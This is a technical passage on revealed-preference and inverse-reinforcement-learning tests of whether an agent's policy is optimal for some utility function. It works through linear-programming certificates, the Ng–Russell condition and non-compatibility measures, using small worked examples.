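These allowances add up around a loop. Suppose the worst final state has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If there are only two huts and a hiker chooses each over the other at different junctions, one of the choices must fall short by the full 1. In Ida's loop, if A is worth 0, B 0.5 and C 1, none of her choices at the junctions falls short by more than 0.5. In a similar loop of eleven huts, each worth 0.1 more than the one before, no choice falls short by more than 0.1. A tester who accepts shortfalls of 0.1 would therefore pass a hiker whose choices go round that loop. Errors can also build up over time, since a policy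 that loses ε at each of ten steps may fall short by 10ε overall.

### Where the test has no force

An agent can fail the test only if different paths lead to the same state. Any single path passes, as shown earlier, and a policy that covers every state also passes if paths never meet again after they separate.

Each final state has an earliest position from which the policy leads to it, which is the final state itself if the policy doesn't lead there from anywhere else. When paths never meet, every arrow points to a final state whose earliest position comes later, so the arrows cannot form a loop.

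Ida would therefore pass if each hut had a logbook recording which junction its guests came from, and the tester treated the logbook as part of the final state. Reaching A from junction 1 would then be a different outcome from reaching it from junction 3, and her three arrows would no longer connect. But if she could alter the logbook, she could reach the same final state by different paths, and could again fail the test. A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* made a similar point: an agent that cares what a ledger says in 2050 could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then change the ledger.

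Rewards before the end also weaken the test. Wentworth told another reader that his theorem can allow for occasional rewards of this kind, but that it has substantial implications only for long stretches without rewards.

His proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, and it fails if some of the state is hidden. He considers random action results simpler to add, but a policy then leads to a lottery over final states, so arrows between single final states are no longer enough.

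## Checking a known policy when results are uncertain

To compare lotteries over final states, the tester has to compare their average utilities. Suppose a hiker's policy takes her to hut A with probability 0.7 and to hut B with probability 0.3, and she could have gone to hut C for certain. Her policy is at least as good as going to C if

0.7 u(A) + 0.3 u(B) ≥ u(C).

The tester knows the probabilities and is looking for the utilities. Each utility is only multiplied by a known number, so the inequality is linear. An arrow from X to Y in the earlier test is the special case u(X) − u(Y) ≥ 0. The policy passes if some allowed utility function satisfies all such inequalities. A computer can check this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values of unknowns subject to linear inequalities.

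### Two menus

In an invented example, a coin toss puts an agent in one of two rooms. Each room offers two lotteries, and each lottery pays either the amount shown or nothing. We fix the scale of the utility function u by setting u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1.

| Room | The agent takes | The agent refuses | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 euros for sure | A 50% chance of 100 euros | u(50) ≥ 0.5 |
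| 2 | A 9% chance of 100 euros | A 20% chance of 50 euros | 0.09 ≥ 0.2 u(50), so u(50) ≤ 0.45 |

Each choice could be optimal on its own, for example with u(50) = 0.6 in room 1 or u(50) = 0.4 in room 2. No single value of u(50) makes both choices optimal, so no increasing utility function makes the policy optimal.

A utility function that decreases with money does fit the agent's choices. With u(0) = 0, u(50) = −0.48 and u(100) = −1, the sure 50 euros in room 1 has an expected utility of −0.48, and the lottery the agent refuses has −0.5. In room 2, the agent's choice has an expected utility of −0.09, and the alternative has −0.096. Whether the agent passes therefore depends on whether the tester restricts the class of utility functions to those that increase with money.

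The tester could have learned something about the agent's attitude to risk from the choice in room 1 alone. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026) develop this use of revealed preference in *Bounding risk aversion*. They bound a person's risk aversion without assuming a formula for the utility function, by applying linear or quadratic programming to a finite number of choices among assets that pay out only in stated events.

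*Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001), by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, is an early study of sequential choices. It uses decision trees, which represent choices and chance events as branches that never rejoin. Any policy would pass the test if every branch ended in a different outcome. The agent with two menus fails only because the same three amounts of money appear in both rooms.

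### Why single departures are enough

This agent has three alternatives to its complete policy. Two of them each change its choice in one room, and these give the inequalities in the table. The third changes both choices. The policy's expected utility minus that of the third alternative equals the sum of the corresponding differences for the first two. If neither of those differences is negative, the third can't be negative either, so the tester doesn't need to check it.

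The same is true of longer problems if the agent's utility depends on the final state or is a sum of rewards. If the agent can't gain from any position by taking a different action once and then resuming its policy, then no alternative policy is better at the last step, where only one action remains. One step earlier, an alternative policy takes some action and then makes a last choice. Replacing that last choice with the agent's own can't make the alternative worse, because the agent's choice is at least as good. The alternative then departs from the agent's policy at most once, so it is no better than that policy. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. If discounted rewards continue forever, the argument works for any finite number of steps, and the rewards after those steps become negligible as that number grows.

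The tester also works backwards to find the lotteries. The lottery from a position is the average of the lotteries from the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities under the policy's action. Weighting by the probabilities for a different action gives the lottery for departing from the policy once. If the policy randomises between two actions, both must be optimal, so the inequality between them becomes an equation.

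The shortcut works only if the tester checks every position, including those the agent never reaches. Suppose the potter accepts the dealer's 40 euros but would sell to the stallholder for 30 if she got to the fair. Under U(g) = g, her Monday choice passes if the tester compares it only with refusing the dealer and then selling to the stallholder. The tester finds the mistake by checking her Saturday choice, because the auction is worth more than the stallholder's 30 euros.

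A tester who wants the policy to be optimal only from Monday needs a different linear program:

1. Add an unknown number for each position. At the end, this number is the utility of the final state.
2. For every action at every earlier position, require the number to be at least the average of the numbers at the possible next positions. No policy can then be worth more than the number at the position it starts from.
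3. Require the observed policy's expected utility from the start to be at least as high as the number there.

A curved function of the return g, such as 10√g, is not a sum of per-step rewards. The tester can still check single departures from the policy by including the running total of rewards in the state, so that each final state records the return.

This does not work if the agent cares about averages over many runs. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes goals that apply a utility function to each run from goals that apply it to the expected returns. His example of the second kind is a commuter who wants a low average travel time over months or years. If the function of the averages is curved, testing one change to the policy at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a buyer visits one of two shops at random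 each day and orders tea or coffee there. A supplier pays her a bonus of 1 if she orders only coffee, 2 if she orders only tea and 0 if she mixes them. If she always orders coffee, changing her order in one shop loses the bonus, but changing it in both doubles the bonus.

### The Ng and Russell condition

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning puts all the single departures into one formula, for an agent that discounts the future and whose reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, with one entry for each state, and V the list of discounted sums that the policy earns from each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so

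V = R + γP_π V, which gives V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Taking action a once and then resuming the policy earns R + γP_a V. The policy is optimal if this is never more than R + γP_π V. The R on each side cancels, and so does γ if it is above zero, leaving (P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition:

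(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

This is one inequality for each state and each action. The first factor, P_π − P_a, is the change in the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows its policy instead of taking a. The second factor gives the expected number of visits to each state from a given starting state, with later visits counting less. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) expands it as the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, in which each term gives the discounted probabilities of being in each state one step later than the term before. Multiplying the two factors gives the extra discounted visits to each state that the agent gets by following its policy instead of taking a, and R weights those visits by the reward in each state.

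In the earlier example of the agent with two rooms, suppose the door between them opens only four times in five, and let γ be 0.9. Under the first policy to test, the agent tries the door in room 1 and stays in room 2.

| Starting room | Discounted visits to room 1 | Discounted visits to room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 8.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |

In room 1, trying the door instead of staying raises the chance of being in room 2 at the next step by 0.8 and lowers the chance of being in room 1 by the same amount. This changes visits to room 1 by 0.8 × (0 − 1.22), or about −0.98, and visits to room 2 by 0.8 × (10 − 8.78), or about 0.98. The condition is therefore 0.98(R₂ − R₁) ≥ 0. Departing from the policy in room 2 gives the same inequality, so the policy is optimal for any reward function that assigns room 2 at least as high a reward as room 1.

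For the agent that always tries to switch, the calculation gives 0.52(R₂ − R₁) ≥ 0 in room 1 and 0.52(R₁ − R₂) ≥ 0 in room 2. Both conditions hold only if the rewards are equal, the same result as when the door always opened.

Komanduru and Honorio also state the condition geometrically. For each state and action, they treat the extra visits as the coordinates of a point. A reward function fits if all the points lie on a plane through the origin or on one side of it. If the origin is inside the shape that the points enclose, no useful reward function fits. If it is on the edge of the shape, some reward function fits, but the policy always ties with at least one departure. If it is outside the shape, some reward function makes the policy strictly better than every departure.

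They say that no nonzero reward function fits in the first case, but "nonzero" should be "non-constant". Discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example, so the extra visits add up to zero and a constant reward satisfies every inequality. The zero sum also means that the points all lie on one flat surface, so "inside" has to mean inside the shape as drawn on that surface. For the agent that always tries to switch, the points are (−0.52, 0.52) and (0.52, −0.52), and the origin lies on the line between them.

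### Keeping out the empty solutions

Constant utility functions satisfy every inequality in this section, so the tester has to give the linear program an objective that favours non-constant functions.

If the tester knows how the outcomes rank, as with money, the simplest method is to fix the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 and require each outcome's utility to exceed that of the one below it by some margin. The program maximises this margin. If the largest margin is positive, a strictly increasing utility function fits. The program has no solution for the two menus.

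If the tester has no such ranking, the program can keep the utilities between 0 and 1 and maximise the sum of the policy's leads over its single departures. No lead can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every departure ties with the policy, in which case all policies are equally good. A positive sum means the utility function makes at least one available policy worse than the best.

Ng and Russell's program is not quite suitable for this test. It adds up only the smallest lead in each state, which is zero whenever a second action has the same effects as the agent's own. It also subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and if the penalty is heavy enough, the best solution is the zero reward even when a non-constant function fits. These choices help to pick one reward function out of many, but a tester who only wants to know whether a non-constant one exists should drop the penalty and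 add up all the leads.

Komanduru and Honorio instead require every lead to be at least 1 and look for the smallest rewards that achieve this. This requirement rules out constant functions, but it also rejects any agent that is indifferent between two actions. They accept this because even a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can break a fit that depends on an exact tie. When the tester knows the probabilities exactly, this reason doesn't apply, so the sum of the leads is the better choice.

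### What a failure looks like

A tester who reports a pass can show the utility function as proof. There is also a proof of failure that others can check without running the program again. For the two menus, without fixing the scale, the inequalities are

u(50) ≥ 0.5 u(100) + 0.5 u(0)

0.09 u(100) + 0.91 u(0) ≥ 0.2 u(50) + 0.8 u(0).

Adding 0.2 times the first inequality to the second cancels the u(50) terms and leaves u(0) ≥ u(100). This contradicts the requirement that more money is better, so the weights 0.2 and 1 are the certificate of failure.

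The weights also have a practical meaning. Imagine that the agent visits room 2 five times as often as room 1, so that in 600 runs it is in room 1 for 100 and in room 2 for 500. On average, its choices and the ones it refused would pay as follows:

| | Runs paying 100 euros | Runs paying 50 euros | Runs paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries taken | 45 | 100 | 455 |
| Lotteries refused | 50 | 100 | 450 |

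By choosing the other lottery in both rooms, the agent would have turned five runs that pay nothing into five that pay 100 euros. Anyone who prefers more money would want that, whatever their attitude to risk. Green and Osband mention a 1987 result by Border that if an agent can also choose any mixture of the available lotteries, and its choices never lose in this way, then some expected utility function fits them.

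Certificates always exist because of the theorem of the alternative. For any finite list of linear inequalities, either some values satisfy them all or there are nonnegative weights with which the inequalities add up to something impossible, such as 0 > 0, but not both. Ida's loop of huts is the simplest case. Her choices require u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) to be at least zero, and with weights of 1 these differences add up to zero. If any of her preferences were strict, the inequalities would add up to 0 > 0.

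The earlier doctor example showed that the region of probabilities where she chooses a treatment cannot have a gap in it. Behaviour can meet that requirement and still not be optimal for any utility function. Green and Osband's theory has its own kind of certificate, which can reveal these harder-to-see conflicts.

Suppose there are three diseases and five treatments. Each combination of disease probabilities is a point on a flat map, and the doctor's behaviour divides the map into five regions, one for each treatment. In one of Green and Osband's examples, the middle region is a square, with another region on each of its four sides. A border runs outwards from each corner of the square, between two of the outer regions. These borders all slant the same way around the square, like the blades of a pinwheel.

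On a border the doctor must be indifferent between the two treatments, and either one's advantage over the other grows steadily with distance from the border. The right-hand treatment's advantage over the middle one grows at some rate r, and the top treatment's advantage over the middle one grows at some rate t. At a point x to the right of the top right corner and y above it, these advantages are rx and ty. The border between the right-hand and top treatments must therefore run where rx = ty. In the example this border rises by 1 for every 2 it goes across, so t must be twice r.

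The same calculation at the other three corners makes the left-hand rate twice the top one, the bottom rate twice the left-hand one, and the right-hand rate twice the bottom one. Together, the four corners require r to equal 16r, so r is zero and the right-hand treatment is never better than the middle one. Green and Osband rule this out because they require each treatment to be strictly the best at some probabilities. Any three corners are consistent, so the tester must combine all four to find the conflict.

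The general theorem applies the same idea to any number of treatments. Each border determines the direction in which one treatment gains on another, but not the rate. A utility function fits if and only if the tester can choose positive rates so that the changes cancel around every loop of neighbouring regions. This condition is again a set of linear inequalities.

The doctor can fail because she doesn't know the disease when she acts, even though rewards on states and actions can make any deterministic Markovian policy optimal. Her utility may depend on her action, but the utility of a treatment for a disease has to be the same for every patient who has it, whatever the symptoms suggested. If utility could also depend on the symptoms, the tester could reward the doctor for whatever she prescribed.

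If the four borders lay along the diagonals, all the rates would be equal and the doctor would pass. Green and Osband point out that an arbitrarily small rotation of those borders makes her fail, so a small error in measuring her behaviour could lead a tester to reject someone who does maximise expected utility. A tester therefore needs to know how large the violation is, as well as whether one exists.

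### Sets and orderings of policies

Sometimes the tester knows more than one policy. An agent might vary its behaviour from run to run but always avoid certain policies, and the tester may want to know whether some reward function makes the policies it uses strictly better than the ones it avoids. Abel and colleagues study this problem from the designer's side. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of courses of events. For each kind they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. (A Markov reward function may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history.)

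Their main example is the earlier task of taking a different action in each of two states. In a concrete version, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and has tea or coffee in each. On some runs it has tea in room 1 and coffee in room 2, and on others the reverse, but never the same drink in both. The reward may depend on both the room and the drink.

The values of the two policies the agent uses add up to the rewards for tea and coffee in rooms 1 and 2, each counted once with the discount for its room. The values of "always tea" and "always coffee" add up to the same total, so the agent's two policies can't both be strictly better than these two. This is another certificate of failure with equal weights.

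Abel and colleagues decide such cases with a linear program:

1. List the policies outside the acceptable set that differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one state. They call this list the fringe.
2. For each acceptable policy and each one on the fringe, calculate the expected discounted visits to every combination of state and action. Multiplying these by the unknown rewards gives the policy's value.
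3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value, and to beat every policy on the fringe by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward function does.

In practice the tester must also cap the rewards, since doubling them all would double ε. Checking the fringe is enough for much the same reason that checking single departures was. In the paper's appendix, Abel and colleagues use the fact that any policy can reach an optimal one through a series of improvements that each change the action in one state. If the best policy were outside the acceptable set, a series starting inside the set would have to leave through the fringe, but every fringe policy is strictly worse than those in the set. With one acceptable policy, 10 states and 3 actions, the fringe contains 20 of the 59,049 deterministic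 policies.

Requiring the acceptable policies to have equal value can change the result. Suppose the agent with two drinks uses every policy except "always coffee". Any rewards that make the other three equally good also make "always coffee" equally good, so the program finds no solution. But if tea earns 1 and coffee 0 in both rooms, all three are better than "always coffee", although "always tea" is the best. Abel and colleagues treat this as a second, looser way to express a task, in which the acceptable policies must beat the others but may differ in value.

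To see how common it is for a task to be inexpressible by any reward function, researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and ran the program on each set. In nearly all the environments, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

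They also show that the program runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but this depends on allowing rewards to take any value. If a tester allows only rewards of 0 and 1, for example, deciding whether any reward function fits a given ordering is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For several environments with the same states and actions, a tester can put all the inequalities into one program to look for a single reward function. Sometimes a function exists for each environment separately but none exists for all of them together, so watching an agent in a second environment can reveal a conflict that was not visible in the first.

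### Consistent agents that fail

All these linear programs assume that the agent weights utilities by their probabilities. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to set out when preferences between lotteries have this form. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two it prefers. If one lottery ranks between two others, the agent must be indifferent between that lottery and some mixture of the other two.

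They describe an agent that meets the first two conditions but not the others, because it treats some event, such as a fire, as an unacceptable risk. The agent prefers any plan with no chance of fire to any plan with some chance. It compares safe plans by how much money they bring, and risky plans only by their chance of fire. Offered 50 or 100 euros with no risk, it takes the 100. If both options carry a 1 per cent chance of fire, it is indifferent between them and may take the 50. The fire terms then cancel in the tester's inequality, leaving u(50) ≥ u(100), which no function that increases with money can satisfy.

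This agent fails the test even though it ranks all its options consistently. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that agents with preferences like these can still have optimal policies, and that a step-by-step rule similar to the one for rewards characterises those policies.

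## Measuring how far a policy falls short of optimal for a given utility function

The agent with the two menus fails the test, but if it values money euro for euro, its only mistake is to take a lottery worth 9 euros on average when it could have had one worth 10. A yes-or-no test can't distinguish this from a much worse mistake. To do that, the tester calculates the non-compatibility of the policy π with a utility function U:

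J\*(U) − J^π(U).

The result is never negative, and the feasible set consists of the functions in the class for which it is zero. The same formula applies to a reward function, with J as the expected sum of rewards.

### Near misses and wide misses

Lazzati and colleagues explain the measure with their example of an agent that can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and eats the muffin. Here are three reward functions they consider:

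| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₃ | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

None of the three is in the feasible set, but describing the agent with r₂ would be a much larger error than describing it with r₁.

A function with a low score can still be wrong about the agent's other preferences. If the agent likes cake and hates soup, r₃ is badly wrong about those preferences, but it has the same score as r₁ because eating the muffin is no evidence of how the agent ranks cake and soup.

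A tester who sets a threshold above zero accepts every function in the feasible set and some nearby functions. If there are H steps and each reward lies between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most 2H, so a tester who sets the threshold at 2H accepts every reward function.

Lazzati and colleagues also define a version for an agent that is not optimal, such as a person attempting a hard task. The tester must know in advance that the agent's shortfall, J\* − J^π, lies between two limits, a and b. The non-compatibility is then the distance from the shortfall to that range, and is zero if the shortfall is inside the range. If the tester knows that the muffin eater's shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2, r₁ scores 0.04 and r₂ scores 0.8. A function that makes the muffin the best option scores 0.05, because under that function the agent does better than the tester expects.

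This version suits someone who already believes the agent pursues a reward imperfectly. A tester who wants to know whether the agent could be optimal should set a to zero, so that optimal behaviour passes. This is the same as using the original measure with b as the threshold.

### Tracing the shortfall to particular choices

To find which choices cause a shortfall, the tester can calculate the loss at each position, which is the best expected utility achievable before the agent acts minus the best still achievable after its action. The non-compatibility is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the probability that the policy reaches that position. This works because the best achievable expected utility starts at J\* and each action lowers it by the loss at that position. Chance leaves it unchanged on average, and at the end it equals the utility the agent receives, which averages J^π.

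The potter's neighbour refused the dealer's 40 euros and then sold her vase to the stallholder for 30. If her utility equals the euros she receives, she lost nothing by refusing, because the auction was worth 50, but she lost 20 by selling to the stallholder instead of entering the auction. Under U(g) = 10√g, she lost about 8.5 units of utility by refusing, the difference between the utilities of 40 and 30 euros, and selling to the stallholder was the right choice once she was at the fair. Which of her decisions was a mistake therefore depends on the utility function.

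Choices the policy never reaches add nothing to the total. Under U(g) = 10√g, the potter's plan to enter the auction would lose 4.8 on Saturday, but she accepts the dealer's offer on Monday, so her non-compatibility is zero. If the dealer failed to turn up one Monday in ten, her non-compatibility would be about 0.5. To include positions the agent never reaches, a tester has to calculate the shortfall from each one separately.

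### When past earnings matter

Lazzati and Metelli apply the measure to utility functions of the return. They assume that the tester knows the reward for each step, which lies between 0 and 1, and wants to learn the agent's attitude to risk. With H steps, the return lies between 0 and H, and they consider every continuous, strictly increasing utility function U with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Fixing these two values doesn't rule out any behaviour, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged. A linear function represents an agent that cares only about the average return, a concave function represents one that avoids risk, and a convex function represents one that seeks risk.

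If the result of every action is certain, U has no effect on which policies are optimal, because each policy leads to a single return and every increasing function ranks the highest return first. The agent passes with every function in the class or with none, so its behaviour gives no information about its attitude to risk. The size of a shortfall still depends on U. An agent that takes a sure 30 euros when it could have a sure 40 falls short by U(40) − U(30), which could be large or tiny.

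When results are uncertain, the best choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. In Lazzati and Metelli's wallet example, the agent chooses between a sure 50 euros and a gamble on 150 euros or nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the gamble has even chances and U(g) = √g.

| Already in the wallet | Expected utility of the sure 50 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 7.07 | 6.12 |
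| 1,000 euros | 32.40 | 32.77 |

Taking the 50 with an empty wallet and gambling with a full one are both optimal for the square root utility function. Its curve bends sharply near zero, where losing the gamble would leave much less utility than taking the 50, but is almost straight around 1,000. With U(g) = g, the gamble would be better in both cases.

J\*(U) therefore has to be the maximum over all policies, including those that depend on history. If the tester compared the agent only with the best Markovian policy, the measured shortfall would be too small, and could even be negative for an agent that took its past earnings into account.

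### Finding the optimum by adding the running total

There are usually far too many history-dependent policies to compare one by one. But for a utility function of the return, the only part of the past that matters, apart from the present state, is the total earned so far. Lazzati and Metelli use a method from Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) that includes this total in the state:

1. Replace each state s with the pairs (s, y), where y is any total the agent might have earned by the time it reaches s.
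2. When an action earns r, change the total from y to y + r. Keep the original probabilities for the next state.
3. Give no reward before the last step, and then give a reward of U(final total).
4. Work backwards from the last step, finding the best action for every pair.

In the wallet example, the state where the agent chooses becomes two states, one with a total of 0 and one with a total of 1,000. Each row of the table shows the calculation for one of them. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal Markovian policy, whose value from the start is J\*(U).

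The number of possible total rewards can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli limit this number by rounding the rewards. If every reward is a multiple of 0.01, for example, the total after H steps can take at most 100H + 1 values.

This method works only if the tester knows the rewards. Otherwise the state would have to record the agent's whole history, which would make the model much larger and could let any behaviour pass the test.

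Lazzati and Metelli also state that the best Markovian policy, which ignores what the agent has already earned, can fall short of the optimum by 0.5. In their construction, an agent earns 1 or 0 with equal probability and then reaches the same state either way, where it can take a sure 0.5 or gamble on winning 1. Their proof contains a slip. It relies on an equation with no real solution, and the approximate value they use gives a gap of about 0.40. The same construction does reach 0.5 with five steps instead of their four.

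For example, suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.4, and the utility function has these values:

| Return | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1.72 | 1.8 | 1.88 | 4.5 | 5 |

The agent's expected utility then depends on its earlier earnings as follows:

| Earned so far | Expected utility of the sure 0.5 | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
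| 1 | 1.88 | 2.88 |
| 0 | 1.72 | 0.72 |

The best policy is to gamble after earning 1 and take the sure 0.5 after earning 0, which gives an average utility of 2.30. Always gambling, never gambling, and choosing at random without regard to past earnings each give 1.80, a gap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. With a linear utility function there would be no gap, because some Markovian policy would be optimal.

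### The lowest score in the class

The agent with the two menus takes a sure 50 euros over an even chance of 100 in room 1, and a 9 per cent chance of 100 over a 20 per cent chance of 50 in room 2. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 as before, its non-compatibility depends on u(50):

| Utility function | u(50) | Shortfall in room 1 | Shortfall in room 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
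| Square root | 0.707 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Square | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Lazzati and Metelli add up shortfalls this way when an agent acts in several environments, and here each room counts as one environment. If both rooms are instead part of a single environment and a coin toss determines which one the agent is in, the non-compatibility is half that sum.

No increasing function gives a total loss below 0.01. If u(50) is below 0.5, the agent loses 0.5 − u(50) in room 1. If u(50) is above 0.45, it loses 0.2u(50) − 0.09 in room 2. The total falls as u(50) rises to 0.5, because the loss in room 1 shrinks faster than the loss in room 2 grows. Above 0.5, only the loss in room 2 remains, and it keeps growing.

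The weights in the earlier certificate of failure give another proof. If we add 0.2 times the shortfall in room 1 to the shortfall in room 2, the u(50) terms cancel and the result is at least 0.01 for every function. The plain sum of the two shortfalls is at least as large as this weighted sum, so it is also at least 0.01.

The best-fitting utility function also depends on how often the agent faces each choice. If the agent visited room 2 ten times as often as room 1, the weighted total loss would be lowest at u(50) = 0.45, where all of the loss is in room 1.

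Finding the lowest score is a convex problem, which makes it much easier to solve because a search can't get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest score. The expected utility of any one policy is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes, so it is linear in those utilities. J\*(U) is the largest of these linear functions, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. Subtracting J^π(U), which is linear, leaves it convex. The class of utility functions is also convex, because any weighted average of two increasing functions with the same end values is another such function.

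A linear program can find the minimum. Lazzati and Metelli instead adjust the utility function in small steps. At each step they find a policy that is optimal for the current function. They then lower the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the observed policy does, and raise the utility of those it produces less often, while keeping the function increasing.

If the lowest score is positive, no function in the class is compatible with the behaviour, and the score measures how close the best one comes. A lowest score of zero usually means that some function is compatible, but the potter's neighbour is an exception. If U(30) = 60 and U(40) = 60.01 on the scale from 0 to 100, her shortfall is only 0.01. The tester can make it as small as desired by bringing the two values closer together, but it never reaches zero because U(40) must be greater than U(30).

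Lazzati and Metelli's search allows functions with flat stretches, so that a minimum always exists. Such a function could set both U(30) and U(40) to 60, and the neighbour would pass. The tester can prevent this by requiring each extra euro to add at least a fixed amount of utility. If that amount is 0.1, the neighbour's shortfall is at least 1. The functions that meet this requirement still form a convex class.

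### Why scores need a fixed scale

Doubling a reward function doubles the non-compatibility, even though the ranking of policies stays the same. Dividing every reward in r₂ by 100 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same as r₁'s, although the scaled function still makes the muffin as bad as the worst option. The zero function gives every policy a score of zero, so if the class contains functions arbitrarily close to zero, every policy passes at any positive threshold.

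*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* considers using the ratio J^π/J\* instead, for rewards that are never negative. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant does. Under r₂ the ratio is 0 for the muffin eater. If we add 9 to every reward, the reward is 9 for the muffin and 10 for the cake, so the ratio becomes 0.9 even though the ranking is the same.

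The paper shows that no formula using only J\* and J^π can avoid both problems. Whenever J\* is greater than J^π, we can turn the two values into 1 and 0 by multiplying both by one number and adding another. A formula unaffected by such changes must therefore give the same result for every such pair, so it can show whether the policy is optimal but not how far short it falls.

The paper keeps the difference as its measure and distinguishes between two uses of rewards. If the agent receives something measurable from the environment, such as money or points, the reward has a natural unit and the size of a shortfall is meaningful. If the reward function only represents preferences, its scale is arbitrary, and so is the size of the shortfall. The scores of two functions are comparable only if the functions have the same scale.

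One solution is to divide the shortfall by J\* minus the expected utility of the worst available policy. The result is always between 0 and 1, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it. The muffin eater scores 0.01 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, however the tester rescales them. Utility functions that make every policy equally good have no score, because it would be zero divided by zero. But this score is generally not convex, so its lowest value is harder to find. Fixing the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, as Lazzati and Metelli do, keeps the problem convex.

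### How economists measure violations

The usual measures for shoppers avoid this problem because they use money or numbers of purchases. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, the most common is probably Afriat's efficiency index. To calculate it, the tester counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, with the same e for every budget. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear.

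Ben, the shopper from the earlier example, spends 10 euros each week when the other week's bundle would have cost 8. At e = 0.8, his budget is reduced to 8 euros, exactly what the other bundle costs, so neither choice shows a strict preference and the conflict disappears. At any higher e, the other bundle costs less than the reduced budget in both weeks and the conflict remains, so his index is 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) interprets the index as a measure of cost inefficiency. On this reading, Ben may be wasting up to a fifth of his money.

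*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes three alternatives. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of purchases that are consistent with one another, often expressed as a share of the total. The money-pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper through a cycle of revealed preferences. A trader could buy each of Ben's bundles in the week when it costs 8 euros and sell it to him in the week when he pays 10, making a profit of 4 euros from the 20 that Ben spends. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of breaking every cycle by discarding revealed preferences. Discarding one of Ben's preferences is enough and costs 2 euros, the amount he would have saved by buying the other bundle.

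The measures differ more clearly if Ben makes another 48 purchases of 10 euros each, none of which creates a new conflict.

| Measure | Two purchases | Fifty purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks, as a share of purchases | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Money-pump index, as a share of spending in the cycle | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost index, as a share of all spending | 0.1 | 0.004 |

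Afriat's index doesn't change, because one serious conflict is enough to determine it. The Houtman–Maks index rises because only one purchase in fifty has to be removed, but it would be the same if the conflict had involved only a few cents. The money-pump index measures the size of the conflict regardless of how rare it is. If there are several cycles, the 2025 study averages the results for cycles of two purchases. The minimum cost index depends on both the number and the size of the violations.

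*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* notes that for many kinds of utility function, a binary search over e finds Afriat's index efficiently, whereas the Houtman–Maks index takes more computation. So does Varian's 1990 index, which can reduce each budget by a different fraction.

Afriat's index is hard to apply to an MDP, which has no budget to shrink. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) has a similar problem with survey questions, and uses the Houtman–Maks index because it doesn't require a natural point to shrink a budget towards. This index also works for simple choices in an MDP. The agent with the two menus has at most one choice in two that can be optimal for the same utility function, and Ida has at most two in three at the hut junctions. The index doesn't show that the first agent comes within 0.01 of passing.

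Non-compatibility is closest to what *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) calls utility efficiency, the extra utility the shopper could have had by choosing perfectly. The study compares this with the money pump for shoppers whose utility is the value of their goods in euros minus what they spend. Such a shopper wastes at least as much utility as the money a trader could extract. If Ben had bought each bundle in the other week, he would have had the same goods for 4 euros less, so he wasted at least 4 euros whatever value he puts on bread and fish. The certificate for the two menus also combines choices so that the unknown utilities cancel.

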